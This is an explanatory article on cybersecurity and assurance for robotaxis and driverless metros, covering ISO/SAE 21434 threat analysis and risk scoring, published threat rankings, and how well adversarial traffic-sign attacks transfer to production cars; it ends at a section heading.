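# Securing self-driving cars and driverless trains, and assuring them before deployment

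## What has to be secured, and who has to show it

Self-driving cars and driverless trains are vehicles that software drives with nobody at the controls. Lille, in northern France, opened a driverless metro in 1983, and dozens of cities now have at least one such line. Cars took much longer, partly because roads are not fenced off. Waymo, the robotaxi (driverless taxi) company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began selling driverless rides to the general public only in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

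Securing a self-driving car or driverless train means protecting it against people who intend to interfere with it. Assuring it means producing evidence that can satisfy someone other than its maker, both before it carries the public and for as long as it does.

The number of vehicles at stake is growing quickly. In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). By the middle of that month it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In February it gave just over 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas, and by the end of October it was in 15 US cities, as Hong noted in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). These national ride totals come from Waymo. For California, Hubbard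 used the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). With 4,488 in November, it looks unlikely to reach the first target. The similarity of the cars matters as much for security as their number. They all run the fifth or sixth generation of one driving system, so a flaw in one car is probably present in thousands.

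### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving the software does. Railways have a separate scale, the grades of automation, whose numbers do not correspond to the SAE levels.

| | Cars (SAE level) | Trains (grade of automation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives; software at most warns or steps in briefly | A driver runs the train on sight |
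| 1 | Software steers or controls speed; a person does the rest | A driver runs the train; equipment brakes it if it goes too fast or too far |
| 2 | Software does both; a person watches the road throughout | Software runs the train between stations; a driver in the cab starts it and handles trouble |
| 3 | Software drives in set conditions; a person takes over on request | Nobody in the cab; an attendant on board |
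| 4 | Software drives within set limits and brings the car to a stop by itself if it cannot go on | No staff needed on board |
| 5 | Software drives wherever a person could | (no such grade) |

Levels 1 and 2, and the warning systems of level 0, are driver assistance, so a human driver stays responsible. A robotaxi is at level 4. It is an autonomous vehicle in the strict sense because its software does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and no human driver is on watch.

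Much of the published evidence on attacks concerns driver assistance, which the literature does not consistently distinguish from self-driving. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensing, lists Tesla and Waymo together as companies rolling out "autonomous vehicles", though most Teslas on the road have only driver assistance. The architecture in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) has a top layer for a human driver with a manual override, but a robotaxi passenger has no such override.

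If someone tricks the sign-reading software of a car with driver assistance, the driver may notice and brake. A robotaxi has no driver to notice, but it usually has more kinds of sensor, and often a stored map that its software can check signs against. The same trick might therefore be worse in a robotaxi or have no effect, and only a test on the robotaxi would show which.

### One trip by robotaxi

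When a passenger books a ride in an app, the company's servers pick a car and send it the address over the mobile network. The car's own computers then do the driving, a sequence that Khan and colleagues divide into perception, planning and control.

Perception starts with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera produces a flat image, and a trained model draws boxes around the objects in it, each with a label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Cameras do badly in low light. Lidar, a laser scanner, sends out infrared pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, which gives precise distances all around the car. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It is less detailed than cameras or lidar, but it measures speed directly and keeps working in fog and rain.

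Sensor fusion then combines these into one picture of the surroundings. In early fusion the software merges the raw data before it looks for objects. In late fusion each sensor's software finds its own objects first, and a matching rule decides which of them are the same thing. A common rule projects the laser's box onto the camera image and divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover:

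overlap score = shared area ÷ (area of box 1 + area of box 2 − shared area)

If two boxes of 2,000 pixels each share 1,500, their overlap score is 1,500 ÷ 2,500, or 0.6, and software with a threshold of 0.5 treats them as one pedestrian. An object that only one sensor reports is harder to handle. A rule that accepts any single detection makes the car brake for things that are not there, while a rule that requires agreement can discard a real person whom only the laser detected. Every fusion rule strikes some balance between these errors, and Khan and colleagues argue that this makes the rule itself a target, since an attacker can exploit the way it settles conflicts.

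The car must also find its own position. Satellite positioning gives its absolute position, and a motion sensor that tracks acceleration and orientation fills in when the satellite signal drops. Software combines the two, often locating the car to within centimetres, with a map as the reference. Planning software predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path.

Control turns the path into steering and braking. The commands travel over the in-vehicle network, the wiring through which the car's control units exchange messages; each control unit is a small computer with a job such as braking. How early the command has to arrive is a matter of school physics. A vehicle moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes bite and a deceleration *b*, needs a distance of

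*d* = *v·t* + *v²* ÷ 2*b*

A car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second) needs about 22 metres to stop, assuming half a second of delay and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. If its perception system first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, even good planning and brakes cannot stop it in time.

Khan and colleagues point out that each stage in the chain relies on the previous stage's output being correct. If a brake unit is ordered to stop the car for a phantom obstacle, it will carry out the order exactly, and the car may end up standing still in fast traffic even though no component has failed.

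A robotaxi's security also has to cover systems outside the car. Over-the-air updates deliver new software by radio, so a maker can change every vehicle without calling any of them to a workshop. Waymo had solved one of its two November problems before it filed the recall, but was still working on a remedy for the other at the end of the month. The company's servers hold bookings and send cars where they are needed. Remote assistance staff advise when the software meets a situation it cannot resolve. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that early in 2026 Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, and that the company says they do not directly control the car. Someone who got into the update system could in principle reach every car, whereas tampering with a street sign affects the cars that drive past it.

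When neither the software nor remote staff can fix a problem, the car makes a safe stop, ideally at the kerb, though how safe that is depends on where it stops.

### One trip by driverless metro

Before a metro train moves, a computer in the control centre requests a route for it, while staff there oversee the timetable. The interlocking, equipment that prevents conflicting routes, locks the points (the movable rails at a junction) and confirms the path. A trackside computer then calculates how far the train may go, normally to a point short of the train in front, and sends that limit to the train by radio. Railway engineers call the limit a movement authority, and this kind of signalling communications-based train control.

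An onboard computer works out the train's position from the turning of its wheels, corrected by beacons fixed along the track. By the same stopping formula, a train travelling at 20 metres a second, with a two-second delay and a gentle deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, needs 240 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least that far before its limit. One part of the onboard equipment drives the train. Another, automatic train protection, continuously compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it.

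The radio link has to keep working throughout. If no messages arrive for more than a few seconds, the onboard computer brings the train to a standstill, which is the railway's safe state. Control-centre staff can then speak to the passengers and, if necessary, send someone to drive the train to the next station.

A robotaxi decides whether to proceed using its own sensors and software, which have to establish from moment to moment that the road is clear. A metro train receives permission to proceed from the trackside, and fences and platform doors largely keep the line clear, so many driverless metros run without cameras or lasers watching the track ahead. Research on car security therefore concentrates on sensors, while research on railway security concentrates on messages and the equipment that issues them. Driverless trains on open main lines need both their sensors and their messages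 secured, because they also have to deal with level crossings and trespassers.

### Safety, security and trust

Safety is freedom from unreasonable harm caused by accidents or faults, while security is protection against deliberate interference. A design can do well on safety and badly on security, and duplicate sensors are a simple example.

Suppose that a laser scanner fails on one trip in 10,000 (an invented figure) and that the maker fits two of them. If the failures are independent, both scanners fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. But if an attacker finds a way to blind this model of scanner, the same method works on both, so their failures are no longer independent and the second scanner adds almost no protection against that attack. Tsai and colleagues similarly say that more sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who already knows the sensor.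 Mixing different kinds of sensor works better, though they add that combinations of camera and laser still struggle when an attacker targets several sensors at once.

Similarly, a metro train that stops when it loses radio contact protects its passengers from a collision, but this safe stop also lets an attacker halt the line by cutting off the radio.

Both examples reflect a difference between the evidence available for safety and for security. Engineers can estimate how often a part breaks by counting past failures. They can't estimate how often someone will attack in the same way, because attackers choose their moment and adapt to the defences they find. Security arguments therefore rely on what an attacker could do and would want, rather than on frequencies as safety arguments do.

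Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is what people feel, while trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves reliance, as shown by evidence. Someone who has taken 100 uneventful robotaxi rides will probably trust the car, but those rides are weak statistical evidence that it is safe. After *n* trips without an incident, one can be 95% confident only that the true incident rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or 3 in 100 trips in this case.

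Waymo's volume, 15 million rides in 2025 by its own count, largely removes that difficulty for ordinary accidents but helps much less with security. Millions of trips without an attempted attack show that attackers have had little interest so far, but they reveal very little about how well the defences would hold if that changed.

### Who does the work

The maker designs the vehicle or its driving system, lists the threats, and makes the case that the result is safe and secure enough. The operator runs the service, maintains the vehicles, employs the control-room or remote staff, and is responsible for what happens during operation. Waymo does both jobs, fitting its own computers and sensors to vans from the carmaker Zeekr. In a metro, the maker is usually a signalling supplier and the operator a separate transport company.

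An independent assessor reviews the maker's argument and evidence but takes no part in producing them. Such reviews have long been routine for railway signalling. Robotaxi companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves whether to hire an assessor.

The approval authority can refuse approval. European authorities mostly decide before sale, through type approval, in which a government checks a vehicle model before allowing it to be sold. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, the federal regulator steps in afterwards, and individual states control who may run cars without a driver.

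Waymo's recalls in November 2026 are an example of how the American arrangement works. The company's recall documents list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. In one case a Waymo briefly drove on the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared the company's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and barred it from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Within days it had also filed two recalls with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). One covered the closed lanes, and the other covered cars that did not stay stopped when police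 directed traffic by hand. This was a safety problem with no attacker involved, and it was noticed because cars in the wrong lane are easy to see.

Outside researchers at universities, security firms or non-profit institutes test the others' claims. They rely on what the companies publish or are legally required to disclose. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, ran into this limit while preparing *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is the only robotaxi firm that volunteers its driverless mileage. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts also got incomplete answers when he wrote to the industry about remote assistance in February 2026. Seven companies replied, but none disclosed how often its staff have to step in.

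## Listing the threats and rating the risks

Past attacks reveal little about future ones, so the maker of a self-driving car has to work out in advance what an attacker could do and how much harm would follow. Carmakers do this through threat analysis and risk assessment. They start with a threat model, a description of what needs protecting, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do and want. They end with a decision about each risk. They usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles that SAE and the International Organization for Standardization published in August 2021.

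ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary and gives companies considerable freedom. In *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci note that it specifies what a company must do but not how, and that it does not directly mention fully autonomous vehicles. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) report in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* that most companies have adapted the standard in their own ways, based on discussions with practitioners at seven or more automotive firms.

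### The steps of an assessment

In an invented example, a robotaxi company's cars request help over the mobile network when they cannot resolve a situation, such as a lorry unloading in a narrow street. A member of staff looks at the car's camera pictures and picks one of the paths the car proposes, but cannot steer the car.

The assessment team first defines the item, meaning the system under study and its boundaries. Here the item is the whole remote-assistance link, made up of the car's radio unit, the connection, and the computers and accounts that staff use. A team that left out the staff computers would miss any threat that starts there.

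Next the team lists the assets, each with the property that has to hold. The advice must be genuine, the pictures must stay private, and the link must work when a car needs it. The team then describes the damage to road users if one of these properties failed, and rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. If a car followed false advice into moving traffic, someone could die, so the safety impact is severe. The operational impact might be major if cars across a district stood still because they got no answer, and the privacy impact might be moderate if strangers watched the pictures.

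Impact ratings should depend only on an attack's consequences. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a guide to assessing attacks on a car's chips, warns teams not to raise these ratings because a technique is sophisticated. For example, a sophisticated laboratory attack on an unimportant part still has a low impact.

Many teams use STRIDE to find threats. It is a checklist of six kinds of interference that dates from 1999 and was popularized by Microsoft. The definitions below follow *Autonomous Vehicle Security* (Yousseef, Satam and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the University of Arizona.

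| Category | What the attacker does | On the remote-assistance link |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates someone or something | Poses as a member of staff |
| Tampering | Alters data | Changes the advice on its way to the car |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that the records cannot prove | Denies having sent a piece of advice |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | Watches the cars' pictures |
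| Denial of service | Blocks or overloads a service | Leaves cars waiting without an answer |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond their own | Reaches supervisor functions from an ordinary staff account |

STRIDE helps a team notice gaps, but it doesn't show how severe a threat is. For example, Breier and Hou note that a stolen diagnostic key falls under information disclosure, yet may do major harm to safety and none to privacy. Yousseef and colleagues add that the categories are sometimes too broad for attacks specific to self-driving, such as adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a trained model produces errors). One remedy is to pair STRIDE with something more specific. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) links STRIDE and CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, to the steps of the standard, so readers can trace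 each threat from its description to its risk value.

The team then traces attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from an entry point to the damaged asset. A threat usually has several paths, and in the standard's example the most feasible one sets the threat's rating. Making one path harder to follow therefore doesn't lower the rating if an easier path remains.

### Who might attack

How feasible an attack path is depends on the attacker. The following types cover most of the attackers a robotaxi company has to consider.

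| Attacker | Usual motive | Usual means |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Money from the car, its parts or its contents | Little time, ready-made tools |
| Prankster | Amusement or protest | No special skill, but access to any car on the street |
| Criminal group | Ransom, or data to sell | Hired experts and patience |
| Insider | Grievance, money or outside pressure | A valid account and inside knowledge |
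| State | Espionage, or disruption in a conflict | Teams of specialists and a large budget |
| Researcher | Publication, a reward or safer cars | High skill, their own test equipment and no wish to harm |

An attacker's motive suggests what damage they would seek. A ransom gang gains most from disabling a whole fleet, while a thief needs only one car. Researchers mean no harm, but what they publish can make an attack possible for people who do. Yousseef and colleagues describe a more formal scheme, Intel's Threat Agent Library, which classifies attackers by eight questions, including what skills and resources they have and whether they intend harm.

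Breier and Hou classify attackers by access instead. Their five profiles are the owner of the car, a workshop, an unauthorised stranger, an analyst with a spare unit from the parts market, and a remote attacker who already has software running in the car. An owner who bypasses the speed limiter endangers everyone nearby, but they think teams easily overlook owners because the standard rates harm to road users, so an attack on one's own car seems to fall outside its scope.

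These profiles need adjusting for robotaxis. The company normally owns the car, so its depot staff have the unlimited access an owner would have, which makes them potential insiders. Passengers are strangers to the company and ride with no driver present. The analyst with a spare unit matters wherever every car in the fleet holds the same secret, because the analyst can then learn it from that one unit.

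### Rating the invented link

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for the effort that an attack demands, so a higher total means a harder attack. These are the values as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
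| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A matrix then combines feasibility with impact to give a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, severe impact gives 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and the values for major impact are each one lower.

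For the invented link, a team might arrive at these ratings:

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car accepts false advice | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Cars in one district lose the link | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High | Major | 4 |
| An insider leaks pictures | 0 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 14 | Medium | Moderate | 2 |

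The two threats rated 4 have that rating for different reasons. False advice could kill someone, but producing it takes an expert and up to a month, whereas losing the link is less harmful but much easier to cause. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) contains a worked example with the same last steps, in which major impact with high feasibility gives 4 and moderate impact with medium feasibility gives 2.

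None of the five factors measures motive. The 14 points for the leak reflect how hard it would be for someone on the staff, not how likely anyone on the staff is to want to do it. A team that cares about motive has to consider it earlier, when deciding which attackers to include.

The team now chooses a treatment for each risk. It could avoid the risk of false advice by ending remote path choices and sending a person to every stuck car. It could reduce the risk by having the car verify who sent each message and refuse any path that its own sensors contradict. It could share the risk with a supplier or an insurer by contract, or accept it, which the standard calls retaining it. A company that shares a risk, or retains one because of an assumption, has to record its reasons so that someone can later check whether they still hold.

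The standard sets no risk level above which a company must act. Costantino and colleagues count this among its main weaknesses, because two companies can find the same risk in the same part and treat it differently. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce every risk rated 3 or higher. Under that practice, the invented company would act on the false advice and the lost link but could leave the leak as it is.

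*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews the published methods and concludes that they all stop at goals, requirements or design patterns, so whoever builds the system has to turn these into actual settings.

A new defence should also lower the rating only if somebody has tested it. Breier and Hou illustrate this with an invented gateway (the unit that passes messages between a car's networks) that keeps its secret keys in a security chip. They credit the chip only if they have a summary of the supplier's tests, and a statement that it contains countermeasures would not be enough. With the summary, reading out the keys scores 27 points, so feasibility is very low and the risk is 2. Without it, the same attack scores 8 and the risk is 5.

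### Why ratings expire

Suppose that a year later someone publishes a tool that does the hard part of the false-advice attack. An attacker now needs a day instead of a month, moderate skill instead of an expert's, and no inside knowledge. The access and equipment needed stay the same. The sum falls from 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18 to 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8, so feasibility goes from medium to high and the risk rises from 4 to 5, even though the company has not changed its software.

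Breier and Hou find the same effect in published attacks on real components. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its own software. They give the attack 27 points for the first person to attempt it, because working out how takes months. The total is 11 for someone who follows the published work and has unlimited access to a unit. It would be 15 for a workshop with limited time with the car, and 21 for a stranger who had to remove the part and put it back unnoticed. The attack can therefore receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on the date and who is attacking.

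Breier and Hou conclude that a team should rate such an attack from the start as if the attacker already had the method, since cars stay in service for well over a decade and methods leak out in that time. This cautious rule could leave a team with too many high ratings. Breier and Hou tested their approach on ten published attacks and found none that it would have dismissed, assuming that each had at least a major impact. But all ten attacks had succeeded, so the results could not show how often the rule would lead to expensive tests of parts that would have resisted attack.

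Grimm and colleagues noticed that UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity require makers to keep their risk assessments current, but the ISO/SAE (2021) standard mentions updating them only in a side note. This is surprising because the standard's stated purpose is to help engineering "keep up with state-of-the-art technology and evolving attack methods".

They propose a process that continues for the vehicle's whole life. When someone reports a new weakness, the team looks for a listed attack path that uses it. If there is one, the team rates its feasibility again; otherwise, the team has overlooked a threat and must add it. After incidents on the road, the team should also check its impact ratings, because the real damage may be worse than it imagined.

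A robotaxi company is better placed to do this than a maker of private cars, because it runs its own fleet and can update the cars' software wirelessly. But it has to know which ratings a piece of news affects. The invented company would need to note beside its 18 points that the figure assumes no tool has been published, and have someone watch for one.

### Published rankings of threats

Carmakers rarely publish their assessments, so the threat models open to inspection come mostly from universities. They disagree about which threats matter most.

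The two versions of the Arizona survey report different results. In the 2024 version, Yousseef and colleagues combined STRIDE with DREAD, which scores each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, for a total of 5 to 15. Two threats scored 15: physical damage to sensors or control units, and a form of interception over Bluetooth. No threat on the CAN bus, the most common type of in-vehicle network, scored above 14.

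In the journal version, published a year later, Yousseef, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Security*) derived the DREAD scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams in many industries use to grade software flaws. In-vehicle networks now ranked as the most critical weakness, especially their exposure to attacks that put false or random messages on the CAN bus or silence a control unit. Both versions model a generic layered vehicle, so the new scoring rule is the most likely reason the top-ranked weakness changed.

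It is doubtful how well either ranking applies to robotaxis. The 2024 version puts Tesla's cars at automation levels 4 to 5 and a Jeep Cherokee at 2 to 3, both well above what those cars can do. The best-documented attacks it covers, on a Jeep in 2015 and a Tesla in 2016, were against cars with a driver.

Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) at Florida Gulf Coast University also used DREAD in *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*. They gave each of 42 threats five marks of up to 4 and averaged them. Six threats tied for first place at 3.8: false satellite positions, altered visual input, blocking the CAN bus, corrupting the model that makes driving decisions, a breach of cloud data, and fake software update notices.

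Physical destruction of the sensors tied for first in Arizona's 2024 table but scored 2.8 in Florida's, near the bottom. The Arizona team gave it the full 3 points for affected users, while the Florida team gave it 1 of 4, presumably because the attack damages one car at a time. "Affected users" could mean everyone in the damaged car or everyone who uses the fleet.

The Florida table is also inconsistent. "Flooding the inner vehicle network" gets 3.0 and "Denial of Service on CAN Bus" gets 3.8, although the two entries describe practically the same threat. Again the main difference is in the mark for affected users, which is 1 in the earlier entry and 4 in the later one. Three of the printed averages also do not match their marks. The largest error is for an attack on the car's modem, whose marks average 3.2, but the table gives 2.6.

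A threat model's scope limits which attacks it can rate. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) covers only the sensors and software with which a car perceives its surroundings. It derives eight kinds of attack, from poisoned training data to altered input, and compares them by what the attacker must be able to do and by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It considers other systems, such as the brakes' network, only where they affect vision, so an attack on that network could never top its list. *From Mechanical Lock-Picking to Autonomous Driving Deception* (Lounis, 2026) has a wider scope and groups attacks by whether they target the vehicle's body, its locks and ignition, its electronics and software, or its automated driving.

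These models are more useful as lists than as rankings. A team can go through all of them to see whether it has forgotten something, and their differences in scope help with this. The concern about the CAN bus has the most support among the rankings, as it scores at or near the top in both Arizona versions and in one of the two Florida entries. Anyone relying on a particular rank would first have to look up how the authors understood each heading.

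### Guesses dressed as numbers

The same objection applies to a carmaker's own assessment as to the academic tables. Nobody measured how long an attack on the invented link would take. A group of people agreed on "up to a month", and the tidy whole-number result makes that estimate look more certain than it is.

The scale makes matters worse because it jumps at this point. If one analyst expects the attack to take four weeks and another expects five, the first assigns 4 points for time and the second assigns 17. The total rises from 18 to 31, feasibility falls from medium to very low, and risk falls from 4 to 2. A company that acts on risks of 3 or higher would fix the problem under the first estimate but not the second. The points also vary between sources. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists 10 points for up to six months, where the standard's example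 has 17. With 10 points, the five-week estimate would give a total of 24, low feasibility and a risk of 3.

The result also depends on the choice of method. The simplest of the three methods in the standard is based only on how the attacker reaches the system. It always rates an attack over a network as high, so false advice would start at risk 5, and an attack that needs physical contact as very low.

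The remaining method borrows part of CVSS and multiplies four weights, for the route of attack (*V*), its complexity (*C*), the privileges it requires (*P*) and the need for someone else to take part (*U*):

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

For physical contact, *V* is 0.20 and the other weights are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so *E* can never exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou use this to show that two of the three methods give every physical attack the lowest rating, however well the part is protected. That makes the rating unsuitable for a taxi that leaves strangers alone inside it. Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found the three methods are not interchangeable.

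People rate risks inconsistently even when they use the same method. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 professional users of CVSS to rate common software flaws. The users disagreed about the route of attack and about whether a victim has to take part, both of which go into the formula above. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The inconsistency came more from how the metrics are defined than from the raters' experience.

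Carmakers may do better, since a vehicle assessment takes much longer than the five minutes or so that rating a flaw with CVSS takes on average, but reports from the industry are not encouraging. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) found limits to how realistic and consistent the ratings were within months of a parts supplier adopting the standard. Breier and Hou report that, in this supplier's experience, analysts understood the access factor in very different ways. They know of no measurement that shows how far independent teams agree when using their own method, and leave this to future work.

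The standard's point weights are examples in an annex, and a company may replace them. *PSP Framework* (2023) treats them as fixed and argues that they prevent companies from adapting the model to vehicles. It also argues that they can produce misleading results, which is a fair criticism.

Software could remove some of the inconsistency. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a system that scores each step of an attack on the same five factors, then combines the scores into a rating for the whole path. Such a program can apply the same interpretation of "moderate access" throughout. It still needs accurate information about how long an attack on a particular product takes, and it will repeat any error in that information each time it uses it.

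Defenders of scoring can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer scores to a general verdict. An engineer who calls the link "reasonably secure" is also guessing, and a reviewer can do little with the phrase. With five separate entries, the reviewer can ask why the team chose a month, or whether the manual it treats as restricted has been on the internet for years. Wunder and colleagues found that 85% of their participants considered CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% considered it useful. Their opinion doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, but they know the faults from daily work.

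Some conclusions hold whatever points are assigned to each factor. Breier and Hou define one attack path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and demands no more of any factor. When the tool came out, the false-advice attack's scores for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment went from (4, 6, 3, 1, 4) to (0, 3, 0, 1, 4). Three scores fell and none rose, so the attack became easier on any scale that gives more points for more effort.

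The team can also find out which guess matters by moving each factor in turn one step up or down and working out the risk again. After the tool is out, the total stays in the high band whichever factor moves, so the risk stays at 5. Before the tool is out, one step up in expertise, knowledge, access or equipment lowers the risk from 4 to 3, and one step down in any factor leaves it at 4, so the company would still act. Only a step up in time lowers the risk to 2, below the point where the company acts. If the company can run only one test of the link, it should measure how long the attack takes.

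## Judging attacks on sensors and driving software

A security team that reads about a new attack has to decide whether it would work on the team's own vehicle. Most published attacks on self-driving target the sensors and the software that interprets them, and there are two main kinds. In sensor spoofing, an attacker feeds a sensor false signals so that it reports something that isn't there or misses something that is. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model misread it, such as a road sign with a printed pattern. Papers on both often report success rates of 50% or 90%, but these are hard to compare because researchers test in different places and define success differently.

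### What a success rate measures

| Where the test took place | What the researchers did | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Altered stored camera pictures or laser scans and ran a model on them | Whether a real sensor would pick up the alteration, and whether a car would react |
| Simulation | Let driving software steer a virtual car past the attack | Whether real light, weather and sensors would spoil it |
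| Small test platform | Drove a robot car around a track | Whether a full-size car with more sensors would behave the same way |
| Vehicle on sale | Confronted a production car with the attack | Whether other models, speeds and weather would give the same result |

An attack study's measurements matter at least as much as its test setting. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small robot car that sent camera pictures to a server and received driving commands back. In one experiment they altered the pictures slightly before the server's detector processed them. The detector's recall, the share of real objects it found, fell from 0.68 to 0.15, and its precision, the share of its reports that were right, fell from 0.73 to 0.22. They did not measure how this affected the car's driving. In another experiment they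 left the pictures unaltered and delayed the network traffic between car and server. With a 100-millisecond delay, the car still stopped at all three stop signs on its track. At 150 milliseconds it began to miss them, and at 250 it left its lane.

The altered pictures gave the more dramatic numbers, but the researchers measured how the car drove only in the delay experiment, whose result applies to cars driven by a distant server, not to robotaxis. A detector that misses most objects in single pictures may still work well enough for driving, because a moving car sees each object in dozens of pictures and its tracking software can make up for the misses. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites 2023 work by Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, in which attacks that made a detector miss objects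 more than 70% of the time could still fail to change what the complete driving system did.

What the attackers knew also matters. Researchers often design an attack with full access to the target model, which is called a white-box setting. An outsider has no such access to a carmaker's software. In this black-box setting, the attacker has to work from a publicly available model, and the attack may not carry over to the car.

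### Thirty tests on four production cars

The Irvine group then tested how well published attacks carry over to cars that people can buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three attacks on four cars. All three alter a sign so that software fails to notice it, and all three had worked in their original papers against models that the attackers had not seen.

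The team borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 cars made by some of the best-selling brands in the United States. To shield the manufacturers, they list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without saying which four they tested. They attacked a driver-assistance feature that uses a camera to read signs and shows them on the dashboard. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which makes five sign-recognition functions. The team generated each attack with two public models, so every function faced six altered signs, for a total of 30 combinations.

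The team had to rebuild the attacks from the papers because the original code was not public. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, against 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers, so weak copies are unlikely to explain the results that followed. The team then drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Every car recognised every unaltered sign.

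| Attack (year) | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the altered sign had no effect in any run. The other two attacks worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign recognition of the car that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. No attack worked against the same car's speed-limit recognition.

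Published success rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest published rate but failed on every car, while RP2, with a published rate of 18.9%, fooled one production car in every trial. The overall success rate of 6.67% also understates the risk to owners of the one vulnerable model, whose maker the team informed. Carmakers therefore learn more from testing their own cars than from any average.

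With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would still fail every time in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 might work occasionally. The team counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, and did not test whether any car drove differently. They estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks high, because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

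### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

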